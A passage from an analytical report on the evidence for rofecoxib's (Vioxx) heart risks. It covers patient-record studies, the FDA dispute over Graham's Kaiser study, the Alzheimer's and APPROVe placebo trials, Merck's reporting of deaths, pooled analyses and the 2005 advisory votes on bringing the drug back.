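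Of 2,422 reports made after Vioxx was withdrawn, 2,260 (93%) concerned heart attacks that had happened before the withdrawal. Patadia and colleagues think publicity prompted people to report them, and they ask whether lawyers encouraged some of the reports.

The reconstruction may have missed some early reports. The paper's list of search terms includes "acute myocardial infarction" and "silent myocardial infarction" but not "myocardial infarction", the broader term for a heart attack. If the search did omit that term, this might help explain the surprising finding that the first report arrived only in late 2003.

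Patadia and colleagues used health records from seven European databases, part of a project covering about 30 million people. They compared the rate of heart attacks while patients were taking rofecoxib with the rate when they were not, and called the result a signal if the relative risk was at least 2 and statistically significant. They also checked for protopathic bias, which arises when doctors prescribe a drug for the first symptoms of an illness that the drug then appears to cause.

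A signal appeared in the records in the third quarter of 2000, with a relative risk of 4.5 (interval 2.84 to 6.72). In the second half of that year, patients on rofecoxib had 49 heart attacks, more than twice as many as the rofecoxib group in VIGOR.

A relative risk of 4.5 is too high to take at face value. The method did not correct for confounding, which arises when people who take a drug differ from those who don't in ways that affect their risk. People on rofecoxib had painful joints, and many were old or ill. The relative risk also fell to between 3 and 4 in 2001, to between 2 and 3 in 2002, and then to about 2, possibly because doctors gave the new drug to their frailest patients first. Patadia and colleagues acknowledge that bias might explain the increased risk.

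They also note that an analyst in 2000 would have waited six months to a year for the data, which moves the realistic date to 2001. Merck had submitted VIGOR to the FDA two days before the third quarter of 2000 began, so the health records would not have given the first warning. The records could still have been useful, because Merck could not have used the naproxen explanation against a comparison with people taking no rofecoxib, although it could have blamed confounding.

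### Two ways to search British records

Moslemzadeh and colleagues' 2026 study dealt with confounding more carefully. They used the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a large database of anonymised records from British general practices, and selected adults prescribed rofecoxib at least once between May 1999 and its withdrawal. They excluded anyone who had already had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. Of the rest, 3,218 later had one of these. Their average age was 74, and two-thirds were women.

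The researchers first used a *nested case-control* design, which starts with the people who fell ill (the cases) and looks backwards. They matched each case with up to four other rofecoxib users of the same sex and similar age, from the same practice and at the same time, which gave them 10,745 controls. They found that 42.0% of the cases and 37.5% of the controls had received a prescription for rofecoxib in the previous three months. After adjusting for smoking, weight, other illnesses and some other medicines, they estimated that current users had 1.18 times the risk of people who had stopped more than six months earlier (interval 1.08 to 1.29).

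Everyone in this comparison had taken rofecoxib at some point, so cases and controls had similar reasons for taking it. But 43% of the cases had a history of other cardiovascular disease, compared with 29% of the controls, and adjustment can correct for such a difference only as far as the records describe it.

The second design was a *case-crossover* study, in which each patient served as his or her own control. The researchers checked whether the patient was taking rofecoxib at the start of the three months before the event, then did the same for up to four earlier three-month periods, leaving a gap in between. If the drug triggers heart attacks, patients should be more likely to be taking it just before the event than at other times. They were taking it in 42% of the periods just before an event and 29% of the earlier ones, and the estimated relative risk was 1.83 (1.53 to 2.18).

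Comparing people with themselves removes every difference that stays constant, such as sex, inherited risk and lifelong habits, even if no doctor recorded it. But it can exaggerate the risk of a new drug. If 10% of patients take a harmless painkiller in one quarter and 15% take it two quarters later, anyone who falls ill in the later quarter is more likely to be on it then than before, and a case-crossover study would find a relative risk of about 1.6. Many patients also start an arthritis drug and stay on it, so they were taking it just before the event but not a year earlier.

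Moslemzadeh and colleagues wanted to know how soon the harm would have shown up, so they repeated both analyses using only the data from the first year on the market, then the first two years, and so on. The case-crossover design gave its first significant result after two years, with a relative risk of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25). That is more than twice the estimate for the whole period, but use was growing fast in those years, and the researchers warn that rising use inflates the figure. They also say the fall in use after the 2002 label change may have had the opposite effect.

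The case-control result is less dramatic but easier to trust. After two years, the relative risk was 1.48, but the interval (0.95 to 2.32) was too wide for statistical significance. A third year of data barely changed the estimate but narrowed the interval, giving the first significant result, 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81). An agency that already knew about VIGOR might have been worried enough to act after two years, while one that insisted on statistical significance would have waited another year.

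A 2025 Danish study by Abbasi and colleagues offers some support for the earlier date. As Moslemzadeh and colleagues summarise it, a *case-time-control* analysis could have identified the link with heart attacks after a year and a half, and an ordinary comparison of users with non-users after three and a half years. A case-time-control study makes the same before-and-after comparison in people who did not have a heart attack. It uses the result to estimate how much of the apparent risk comes from growing use of the drug, then subtracts that amount.

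The British study found no sign that higher doses were more dangerous. The relative risk was 1.19 below 25 mg a day and 1.17 at 25 mg or more. The researchers had to assume a low dose for patients whose records didn't give a daily dose, which could have hidden a real difference. The relative risk rose with time, from 1.05 in the first month of continuous use to about 1.25 after three months. Six-week trials, like several in Merck's application, would have missed much of that increase.

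### Three studies done while Vioxx was on sale

The table covers three American patient-record studies from the years before Vioxx was withdrawn. Each risk is relative to the comparison group in that study.

| Study | Patients | Comparison | 25 mg a day or less | More than 25 mg a day | Last data | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | 24,132 on rofecoxib, 151,728 on other NSAIDs, 202,916 non-users | Non-users | No increase found | 1.70 (0.98–2.95) | June 2001 | 2002 |
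| Solomon and colleagues | 54,475 people aged 65 or over | Celecoxib | Increased | Increased | 2000 | 2004 |
| Graham and colleagues | 1,394,764 NSAID users | Celecoxib | 1.47 (0.99–2.17) | 3.58 (1.27–10.11) | December 2001 | August 2004 |

Ray, Stein and colleagues (2002), in *COX-2 selective non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and risk of serious coronary heart disease*, used records from Tennessee's expanded Medicaid programme, public health insurance mainly for people on low incomes. The increase in serious coronary heart disease at high doses of Vioxx was on the edge of significance. It was clearer among people who had just started the drug, with a ratio of 1.93 (1.09 to 3.42). New users matter because a study that includes long-standing users misses some of the people the drug harmed early on. Kweder described Ray, an epidemiologist at Vanderbilt University, as an FDA grantee.

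The FDA could take this study as support for the label it had agreed a few months earlier, which advised against long-term use of 50 mg. But the naproxen explanation could not easily account for the study's findings, because nobody in the comparison group was taking naproxen.

In *Relationship between selective cyclooxygenase-2 inhibitors and acute myocardial infarction in older adults* (2004), Solomon, Schneeweiss and colleagues studied Medicare patients who also had generous drug coverage. According to *COX-2 Inhibitor Controversy*, a commentary for doctors, the patients came from a state programme for elderly or disabled people on low incomes, and those on rofecoxib had a higher risk of heart attack than those on celecoxib. Graham told the senators that a 2004 study, apparently this one, had found an increased risk at both high and low doses. The US Public Health Service and a source outside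 government supported the study.

Doctors prescribed rofecoxib and celecoxib for the same complaints and to similar patients, so comparing the two drugs should involve less confounding than comparing rofecoxib users with people who took nothing. As in VIGOR, however, the result also depends on what the comparison drug does.

The third study was a collaboration between the FDA and Kaiser Permanente, a health organisation with more than six million members in California. The FDA paid part of the cost in August 2001 and August 2002. In *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) identified 8,143 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths among NSAID users, 2,210 of them fatal, and matched each case with four controls. Overall, patients on rofecoxib had 1.59 times the risk of patients on celecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.32).

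Although the study covered 1.4 million people, only 26,748 had taken rofecoxib. The high-dose result is based on ten cases and eight controls, which is why its interval is so wide. The result for standard doses depended on the comparison group. People on those doses had 1.23 times the risk of people who had stopped taking NSAIDs more than two months earlier, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.71, which is consistent with no increase. They had 1.47 times the risk of celecoxib users, because celecoxib users appeared to have a slightly lower risk than the people who had stopped taking NSAIDs.

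That apparent benefit of celecoxib may well not have been real. In December 2004 the US National Cancer Institute stopped a placebo-controlled trial of celecoxib because patients taking it had more heart attacks and strokes. The trial used high doses, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to be cautious about small differences in patient records.

Kaiser's files also lacked good information on smoking, low-dose aspirin and family history. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers telephoned a random sample of the controls, and 817 answered. Smoking and family history were much the same whichever painkiller people took, and the small difference in aspirin use could have been due to chance.

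The study's result for naproxen was probably more damaging to Merck's case than its result for rofecoxib. People on naproxen had 1.14 times the risk of former NSAID users (1.00 to 1.30). Other patient-record studies disagreed on whether naproxen protected the heart. Psaty put the benefit they suggested at 15 or 20%, far short of the 80% needed to explain VIGOR's results.

Psaty cited a 2003 study by Mamdani and colleagues that found no increase in heart attacks on rofecoxib, though it did not examine high doses separately. Kweder emphasised the disagreement among studies when she defended the FDA. She said that heart attacks have so many powerful causes, such as smoking and diabetes, that patient-record studies of them are hard to do and to interpret, and that long placebo-controlled trials offered the best chance of an answer. She also said that Merck or Pfizer had sponsored many of these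 studies directly or indirectly, so using patient records did not guarantee that a study was independent of the companies.

### The dispute over Graham's results

Graham and Kweder gave the Senate Finance Committee broadly similar accounts of how FDA managers had received the Kaiser study. On 11 August 2004, Graham gave his supervisors a draft of a poster he was due to present at a conference in Bordeaux. It concluded that nobody should prescribe or take high-dose Vioxx. After managers objected, he softened the conclusion and presented the poster on 23–24 August with a note that its statements did not necessarily reflect FDA policy.

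Graham said the draft provoked an "explosive response" from the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx. He said that managers pressed him to change his conclusions and in effect threatened to keep him from presenting the paper. According to Graham, the office's director suggested in an email that he change them because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. At a later meeting a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor". Graham also complained that the agency had not cleared his article for publication, although a leading journal had accepted it.

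Kweder described an ordinary review. Every FDA author needs clearance, she said, and Graham's supervisors told him the work was important and he should write it up promptly. Scientists raised questions about the design and statistics, which the poster did not explain in detail. They thought the data did not justify saying that nobody should ever use the high dose, when the label already limited that dose to five days. Graham then revised his conclusions "voluntarily". After the conference, managers asked for a full report within two weeks, and he asked for a deadline of 30 September.

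Some of the scientific objections were reasonable. Ten cases are weak evidence for telling every doctor to stop using a dose, and a study of heart attacks over months can't show whether five days of treatment is dangerous. The email is harder to defend because, if Graham quoted it fairly, the director was asking a scientist to fit his findings to a decision the agency had already made. Kweder's written statement does not mention the email.

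The night before the hearing, according to press reports, the FDA called Graham a maverick who did not follow its procedures. Charles Grassley, who chaired the committee, replied that Graham's immediate supervisor had called the paper "an excellent study and analysis of a complex topic". The Pink Sheet's *FDA Memo Discussed Pulling Vioxx Based On HMO Study* reported that an internal FDA memo had discussed taking the drug off the market because of the Kaiser results. The memo was probably Graham's report, which he delivered on the day Merck withdrew Vioxx.

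A disagreement about how much evidence of harm a regulator needs lay behind the personal quarrel. Graham said the FDA treated a drug as safe until someone showed with 95% certainty that it wasn't, and compared this to refusing an umbrella when the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain. The comparison isn't quite right, because a result that just misses the usual 5% threshold doesn't mean there is a 95% or even an 80% chance that the drug is harmful.

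But he was right that the threshold is a poor guide to action. The p-value for standard-dose rofecoxib in the Kaiser study was 0.054, just above the 0.05 cutoff. An agency would be wrong to read this as no evidence of harm, particularly when it already had VIGOR and the Tennessee study in its files and many other painkillers were on the market.

### How many extra heart attacks?

Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They did not base this on the risks in their own study. They took relative risks from Merck's trials, 5 for high doses from VIGOR and 2 for standard doses from the placebo-controlled APPROVe trial. American pharmacies had dispensed 106.7 million prescriptions for the drug, 17.6% of them for high doses. If $T$ is the number of patient-years of use and $b$ is the rate of heart attacks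 without the drug, the number of extra cases is

$$T\,b\,\left[0.176\,(5-1)+0.824\,(2-1)\right]\approx1.53\,T\,b.$$

For $b$ they used 7.9 and 12.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, the lowest and highest rates in the comparison groups of earlier studies. Their range is consistent with a $T$ of about 7.3 million patient-years, or 25 days per prescription.

The relative risk of 5 assumes that naproxen had no effect on the heart. If naproxen protected the heart about as well as aspirin, the relative risk would be 3.5 and the estimate would fall by about a sixth.

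The choice of $b$ matters more. The estimate assumes that ordinary users, who were less healthy than trial patients, had five to eight times the starting risk of VIGOR patients on naproxen (1.5 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years), and that rofecoxib multiplied that risk by the same factor as in the trial. If the drug added a fixed risk for everyone, the estimate would be much lower. The excess was about 6 per 1,000 patient-years in both VIGOR (heart attacks) and APPROVe (heart attacks and strokes), or about 44,000 cases over 7.3 million patient-years.

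Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, because Merck's trials included few people with heart disease. In the British records, the increase was statistically significant only among patients without a history of cardiovascular disease. This is weak evidence against the assumption that the drug multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor.

Graham had earlier used the smaller risks from the Kaiser study to estimate nearly 28,000 cases, which he called extremely conservative. He told the senators that 30–40% of the people in the larger estimate had probably died. In the Kaiser study 27% of cases were fatal, and the published paper cited a national figure of 44%. Applying those two rates to the range of 88,000 to 140,000 cases gives between 24,000 and 62,000 deaths.

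Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a far larger number, a potential 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. This number comes from multiplying 80 million users by the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients in APPROVe. At a rate of 6 extra events per 1,000 patient-years, it would take more than two and a half years of treatment to reach 16 per 1,000 patients. Most people took Vioxx for much less time. Grassley put the number of American users at 20 million, and 7.3 million patient-years divided among them averages between four and five months each.

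### From single studies to Sentinel

The studies before the withdrawal were slow. The records Solomon and colleagues used ended in 2000, but their results came out in 2004. Graham's data ended in December 2001, and he finished the main analysis in August 2004. Part of that time went to work that makes such a study credible, such as checking by hand which dose patients were actually taking. A standing system would still have to do this work, but it could have the data and methods ready before a question arises.

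The FDA created Sentinel, a national electronic system for monitoring the safety of medical products, in 2008, the year after Congress reformed the agency's powers. According to Patadia and colleagues, by 2016 it held medical and pharmacy records on 178 million insurance members. Canada had also expanded its capacity for such monitoring by 2018, while Europe had run several projects but had no lasting system.

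A larger database would have solved one of Graham's problems, the small number of cases. A database with 178 million members is about 30 times as large as Kaiser's in California. If the same proportion of members had taken rofecoxib for the same time, he would have had about 2,000 cases on the drug instead of 68, and about 300 on high doses instead of ten. His confidence intervals would have been less than a fifth as wide on the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for relative risks, and chance would no longer have been a serious explanation for his results.

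A larger database doesn't reduce confounding. If rofecoxib users are 20% more likely to have a heart attack for reasons the records don't contain, that difference will remain in a database of any size, and in a large one the misleading result will be statistically significant. The British estimate of 1.18 is small enough that such a bias could have produced it.

The researchers who did the reconstructions in 2018 and 2026 also knew which drug to examine and which illness to look for, whereas an agency in 2000 had many new drugs and many possible harms to check. *The Tell-Tale Heart* warns that prospective searches across drugs must allow for multiple testing. If an agency tested 1,000 harmless combinations of drug and illness at the usual threshold, about 25 would look harmful by chance. But VIGOR had already narrowed the search to Vioxx and one illness by the middle of 2000, and the FDA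 began funding the Kaiser study in August 2001.

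## The placebo-controlled trials and the worldwide withdrawal of 2004

Patient-record studies could not rule out that rofecoxib users were already sicker than other people, and VIGOR could not separate harm by rofecoxib from protection by naproxen. A randomised trial against placebo deals with both problems, because random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance, and a placebo neither causes nor prevents clots. In the formula given earlier, $R=r/(1-n)$, the protection from naproxen ($n$) becomes zero, so the trial measures the effect of rofecoxib ($r$) directly.

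Arthritis patients would not stay on a placebo for years, so Merck ran its long placebo-controlled trials in people who did not need a painkiller but might benefit from rofecoxib in other ways, such as those with early Alzheimer's disease or a history of colon polyps. Participants given the drug took 25 mg a day, half the dose in VIGOR. These trials could show whether that dose was more dangerous than a placebo, but not how it compared with ibuprofen.

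### The Alzheimer's trials

Some researchers thought that inflammation contributed to Alzheimer's disease and that an anti-inflammatory drug might therefore slow it. In April 1998 Merck began a trial in which people with mild memory problems took rofecoxib or placebo for up to four years. In February 1999 it began a one-year trial in people who already had the disease. Rofecoxib helped neither group. People with mild memory problems developed Alzheimer's more often on rofecoxib than on placebo, though the trial's other measures did not confirm this.

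Merck looked at the heart data from these unfinished trials in March 2000, as soon as it had VIGOR's results, and again that September. At the second look, patients on rofecoxib had slightly fewer thrombotic events than patients on placebo, with a relative risk of 0.85 (0.53 to 1.35). This result was the company's best argument that rofecoxib was harmless and that naproxen explained the VIGOR results. The final results, from June 2003, are in Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* of January 2005.

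| Both Alzheimer's trials, final data | Rofecoxib 25 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,069 | 1,074 |
| Patient-years | 1,661 | 1,917 |
| Patients with a confirmed thrombotic event | 42 | 48 |
| Events in the heart | 29 | 25 |
| Strokes and mini-strokes | 14 | 20 |
| Clots elsewhere | 0 | 5 |
| Thrombotic events in the first 18 months | 16 | 32 |
| Thrombotic events after 18 months | 26 | 16 |
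| Deaths during treatment | 36 | 19 |

The overall relative risk was 1.01, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.53, which is good evidence against a doubling of risk at 25 mg. But by the earlier formula for trial size, 90 events give an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of about 1.8, so a 40% increase could easily have gone undetected.

The average also does not show some differences. Patients on rofecoxib had more heart events but fewer strokes. By the approximation used earlier, the relative risk for heart events was 1.3, with an interval from about 0.8 to 2.3, so chance could explain it. The change over time was harder to explain that way. Patients on rofecoxib had half as many events as patients on placebo in the first 18 months and considerably more after that (p = 0.011 for the change). Merck still attributed the change to chance, because the overall relative risk was close to 1 and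 its other trials did not show the same pattern. This was a fair reading in 2003, since nobody had proposed that rofecoxib protects the heart for a year and a half and then damages it. Merck sent the data to regulators in late 2003 or early 2004.

### The excess of deaths

Deaths were about twice as common on rofecoxib as on placebo, at 2.1 and 1.0 per 100 patient-years, with an approximate interval of 1.2 to 3.7 for the ratio. Merck acknowledged that the difference was statistically significant but argued that the drug had not caused it, because the patients had died of many different causes. Eleven deaths on rofecoxib and five on placebo came from thrombotic events. Merck's argument has some force, since a dangerous drug usually causes a recognisable kind of death, but a pattern would have been hard to see with so few deaths from each cause.

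Statisticians can count deaths in a trial in two ways. An *on-treatment* analysis counts a death only if the fatal illness began while the patient was taking the pills or soon afterwards (within 14 days, under Merck's rule). An *intention-to-treat* analysis counts every death in the patient's assigned group, even if the patient had stopped taking the pills. The on-treatment method can miss harm because it leaves out, for example, the death of a patient who feels unwell on a drug, stops taking it and has a fatal heart attack a month later.

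Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents released in lawsuits against Merck to examine how the company reported deaths in these trials. In April 2001, Merck's own intention-to-treat analysis found a significant increase in deaths, with 34 among patients assigned to rofecoxib and 12 among those assigned to placebo, in groups of nearly equal size. Merck did not promptly give this analysis to the FDA or publish it.

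In July 2001, Merck sent the FDA an on-treatment analysis. According to Psaty and Kronmal, it listed 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on rofecoxib and 17 among 1,075 on placebo, and this reporting minimised the apparent risk. The approximate confidence interval for the ratio of the two death rates runs from 0.9 to 3.1, so an FDA reviewer could have attributed the difference to chance. The interval for Merck's internal intention-to-treat analysis runs from about 1.5 to 5.5. The two analyses must also have differed in their dates or in which deaths they covered, because intention-to-treat should include at least as many deaths as on-treatment, yet it has fewer on placebo (12 compared with 17).

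In December 2001, the FDA asked Merck about the safety data. Merck did not take these questions to an institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects people in trials. It also told the agency that the four-year trial had no data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who see the results by treatment group while a trial is running and can recommend stopping it. Without one, nobody outside Merck was responsible for deciding whether elderly volunteers should keep taking a drug when more people were dying on it than on placebo.

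Doctors learned little of this from the journals. *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) points out that the two articles on the trials reported deaths but did not test the difference statistically, and that both described rofecoxib as "well tolerated". The April 2002 label did give the deaths from thrombotic events up to then, eight on rofecoxib and three on placebo, so Singh's complaint that it left out the excess of deaths applies only to deaths from all causes.

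Merck rejected Psaty and Kronmal's account. Jim Fitzpatrick, an outside lawyer for the company, called their claims "allegations that have been made and rebutted in the litigation", according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*. He and a spokesman added that Merck had later sent the FDA revised mortality data, but that doesn't answer the charge of delay.

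Merck could better defend itself by pointing to its weak follow-up. The 14-day rule was its standard method for analysing side effects in all the rofecoxib trials. In the four-year trial, it had information on fewer than half the patients after they stopped treatment, and it had followed those on rofecoxib for longer (a median of 29 weeks, compared with 20 on placebo). Of the 17 later deaths in the rofecoxib group, 11 came more than 48 weeks after the patient had stopped the drug, so it would be hard to blame rofecoxib for them. But Merck could have sent the FDA both analyses in 2001 and explained why it trusted one more than the other.

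### The outcome study Merck planned in 2002

In December 2001, 21 months after it announced VIGOR's results, Merck said it would study the heart risk of its COX-2 inhibitors directly. Merck considered comparing rofecoxib with an older NSAID in people with arthritis. Such a trial would have helped doctors choose between the two painkillers, but like VIGOR, it would have had no placebo group.

Merck also considered a placebo trial in patients with acute coronary syndrome, which means a recent heart attack or a dangerous worsening of angina. These patients have many heart attacks, so a trial could have produced an answer quickly. There was also some reason to think rofecoxib might help them by making the fatty deposits in their arteries less likely to rupture. Merck decided against it, and its objections to this particular trial were sound. Rofecoxib could cause bleeding and fluid retention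 in people who were already unstable. All of them would need aspirin, which might hide a tendency to clot. The results would also be difficult to apply to ordinary arthritis patients.

Merck chose instead to combine the heart results of three placebo-controlled trials designed for other purposes. APPROVe was already under way in people with a history of colon polyps. VICTOR, which began in 2002, was to enrol about 7,000 people after surgery for colon cancer. ViP, which began in 2003, was to follow more than 15,000 men at risk of prostate cancer for six years. Merck completed the protocol for the combined analysis in October 2002 and discussed it with the FDA and the British regulator. A board of outside experts was supposed to monitor heart events across all three trials, but it never met, because the results of APPROVe ended the project about a year after ViP began.

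If this was the 30,000-patient study that Singh thought had never started, he was only partly right, because all three trials enrolled patients. But Merck had made the answer about heart risk depend on trials that would take years for reasons unrelated to the heart.

A trial designed only to measure heart risk could have been much faster. In APPROVe, patients on placebo had 0.78 thrombotic events per 100 patient-years. At that rate, a trial with two equal groups would need about 5,600 patient-years to collect the 65 events that give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk. Merck could have reached that total by following 5,600 people for a year, fewer than it enrolled in VIGOR. If the harm took longer than a year to appear, the trial would have had to run longer, but Merck could still have started it in 2000 and had an answer well before 2004.

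### APPROVe

Polyps are growths on the lining of the colon, and the kind called adenomas can turn into cancer. Merck tested whether rofecoxib would stop new adenomas from forming in people who had had some removed. Starting in February 2000, it enrolled 2,586 such people and assigned 1,287 to take 25 mg of rofecoxib a day and 1,299 to take a placebo for three years.

Rofecoxib reduced new adenomas, which appeared in 41% of patients on the drug and 55% of those on placebo, but it also harmed the heart and arteries. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Fendrick and Greenberg, 2009) gives the final count of thrombotic events as 46 on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. (It also says that patients took the drug for 18 months, which is wrong.) The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11.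 This amounts to one extra thrombotic event for every 139 people who took rofecoxib for a year. Most of the extra events were heart attacks and strokes.

Neither naproxen nor a high dose could explain this result, since the comparison group took placebo and the trial used 25 mg a day, a dose doctors prescribed for arthritis. Chance was still possible but unlikely. Stopping a trial early because of a striking result can exaggerate the effect, but APPROVe was within about two months of its planned end when it stopped, so any exaggeration was small.

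Ten patients died during treatment in APPROVe, five in each group. These results did not support the excess of deaths found in the Alzheimer's trials, but ten deaths are too few to be evidence against it. The patients in APPROVe were younger and healthier than people with dementia.

### Did the risk begin only after 18 months?

When Merck announced the withdrawal, it said that the risk had appeared only after 18 months of treatment. In graphs of APPROVe, the lines for rofecoxib and placebo stayed close together until then and separated afterwards. The trial's published report, by Robert Bresalier and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2005, gave a relative risk of 1.18 for the first 18 months and 4.45 for the rest of the trial.

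If the claim were true, most people who had taken Vioxx would have had little to fear, because they took it for months rather than years. The claim also helped Merck defend its reading of VIGOR. The groups in that trial had begun to differ after about a month, and aspirin starts to prevent clots at once. Merck therefore argued that the early difference looked like protection by naproxen, and that the late difference in APPROVe looked like a separate, slower effect of rofecoxib.

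The evidence for a delay was weak, however. The confidence interval for the first 18 months ran from 0.64 to 2.15, so it included the doubling of risk that APPROVe found overall. With only about 20 events in each group, similar lines on a graph do not establish that the risks were equal. Merck itself observed that the lines separated mostly because events on placebo became rarer after 18 months. There is no obvious reason for a placebo to become safer with time, which suggests that chance played a part.

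Bresalier and colleagues had stated that the risk became apparent only after 18 months, and had supported this with a test of whether the relative risk changed during the trial. Such a test has to assume how the relative risk changes, for instance with time itself or with the logarithm of time. They reported using the logarithm and obtaining a p-value of 0.01. In 2006 the journal published a correction. The researchers had used time itself, and the test with the logarithm gave a p-value of 0.07. They withdrew the statement about 18 months.

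A p-value of 0.07 doesn't prove that the risk was constant, and the Alzheimer's trials had shown a similar change at about the same point. But those trials would also suggest that rofecoxib halved the risk at first, which nobody believes. Other evidence points to earlier harm. In the British records described above, the risk rose within the first three months of use, and Solomon and colleagues found the difference between rofecoxib and celecoxib only in the first 90 days.

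### The last two weeks of September 2004

Unlike the four-year Alzheimer's trial, APPROVe had an external safety monitoring board. On 17 September 2004 the board met to consider preliminary figures, which showed 45 patients with events on rofecoxib and 25 on placebo. It recommended that patients stop taking the pills. Under the trial's rules, the recommendation went first to the committee of researchers who ran APPROVe. The committee agreed and told Merck on the evening of 23 September.

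Merck believed it could have kept Vioxx on sale with a new warning, as it later wrote in its briefing to the FDA's advisers. It chose to withdraw the drug because other treatments were available and, at that time, no placebo trial had found the same danger in them. The company contacted the FDA on 27 September and met its officials the next day. On 30 September it announced the withdrawal and told patients in APPROVe to stop treatment, as the board had advised 13 days earlier.

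British regulators knew by 30 September, when Duff wrote to doctors. At their meeting with Merck on 4–5 October, European regulators agreed to spend the next two weeks reviewing the long-term heart data on all five licensed COX-2 inhibitors, according to the European Medicines Agency. The agency had finished reviewing the same drugs less than a year before. No regulator took part in the decision to stop APPROVe, and Merck decided to withdraw the drug before the FDA heard of the results.

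### When could the combined trials have shown the risk?

In late 2004, Peter Jüni and colleagues published a *cumulative meta-analysis* in the *Lancet* of 18 trials of rofecoxib in people with arthritis and similar conditions. They added the trials to a pool in the order in which the results became available and recalculated the relative risk of heart attack each time. By the end of 2000 the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was already 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

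Jüni and colleagues pooled trials that compared rofecoxib with placebo, naproxen or other NSAIDs. VIGOR presumably supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks, so naproxen could have produced much of the effect. Merck had always kept naproxen trials separate in its own pooled analyses for this reason. Jüni and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested whether the relative risk depended on the comparison drug. They found little sign that it did, but with 52 heart attacks divided among three kinds of comparison, the test could have missed a large difference. They had also left out the Alzheimer's trials, which supplied most of the placebo data available in 2000 and were the most favourable to rofecoxib.

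In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues avoided the naproxen problem by pooling only placebo-controlled trials, which included 30 trials and 20,152 patients. They had obtained Merck's data through the lawsuits, and several of them had worked as consultants for people suing the company. They counted thrombotic events and deaths from any cause, while Merck's last pooled analysis before the withdrawal counted only heart attacks, strokes and deaths from vascular or unknown causes.

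| Data up to | Analysis | Comparison group | Outcome | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | Jüni and colleagues | Placebo or any NSAID | Heart attack | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) |
| December 2000 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | Thrombotic event or any death | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) |
| June 2001 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | Thrombotic event or any death | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) |
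| April 2002 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | Thrombotic event or any death | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) |
| June 2003 | Merck | Placebo | Heart attack, stroke or vascular death | 1.14 (0.77–1.68) |
| September 2004 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | Thrombotic event or any death | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) |

Merck said its analysis showed similar risks on rofecoxib and placebo. But its confidence interval includes the 40% increase that Ross and colleagues found, so the two analyses don't contradict each other. Merck would have needed about 280 events for an 80% chance of detecting a 40% increase and, judging by the width of its interval, it had roughly 100.

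Ross and colleagues included deaths from all causes, which gave them more events and made their analysis more sensitive. But the excess of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials probably produced part of their result, and a sceptic who thought those deaths were due to chance would not have accepted that rofecoxib damaged the heart. Any cumulative analysis is also weakened by repeated testing. A researcher who recalculates after every trial has many opportunities to find a significant result by luck, and should require stronger evidence than the usual threshold at each step.

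Merck's pooled data contained another warning, from trials that had randomly assigned patients to 25 or 50 mg of rofecoxib. In these trials, 18 patients on 50 mg had a heart attack, stroke or vascular death, compared with 8 on 25 mg, even though the 50 mg group had fewer patient-years. The relative risk was about 2.7, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.2. Merck discounted this because the difference came from strokes, most of them in older trials whose events the outside panels had not checked. It preferred a comparison across all its trials, in which the two doses had the same rate. This was weaker evidence because it compared patients from different trials, including elderly people with dementia who had all taken 25 mg.

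The answer therefore depends on what evidence a regulator would have accepted. By the end of 2000 the trials supported a strong suspicion, though naproxen could still explain much of the evidence. By April 2002, when the FDA and Merck completed the new label, the placebo trials alone could have shown that patients on rofecoxib had more thrombotic events and deaths combined than patients on placebo. Merck had sent the FDA updated pooled analyses by then, so the agency could have asked for the full data and counted deaths its own way. Using Merck's narrower outcome, nobody could have shown a clear increase before APPROVe.

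### The votes on bringing Vioxx back

After the withdrawal, it was still unclear whether Vioxx was worse than the drugs patients would take instead. New trial results soon suggested that celecoxib and valdecoxib (Bextra), both COX-2 inhibitors sold by Pfizer, could also cause heart attacks and strokes. The FDA asked 32 outside advisers to review the whole class at a meeting on 16–18 February 2005. They agreed unanimously that both drugs raised the risk, but voted that the benefits justified their sale, by 31 to 1 for celecoxib and by 17 to 13, with two abstentions, for valdecoxib. They also voted 17 to 15 in favour of allowing Vioxx back on the market.

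The *New York Times* reported a week later that ten of the 32 voters had financial ties to the makers of these drugs. Those ten decided the result, voting 9 to 1 for rofecoxib while the others voted 14 to 8 against it. The split doesn't prove that money changed votes, because specialists who treat arthritis might favour more treatments and also be more likely to advise companies.

In 2005, a Canadian expert panel voted 12 to 1 that rofecoxib could return to the market. The panel thought the drug's heart risk was no worse than that of some older NSAIDs.

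Jenkins and Seligman set out the FDA's position in their memorandum of 6 April 2005. They accepted, based on the placebo trials, that COX-2 inhibitors raise the risk of heart attack and stroke. Large trials comparing these drugs with the older drugs diclofenac and ibuprofen showed no clear difference in risk. If the risks are about the same, at least some of the older drugs must also be more dangerous than placebo. Jenkins and Seligman therefore treated heart risk as an effect of the whole class, except aspirin, unless long trials showed otherwise.

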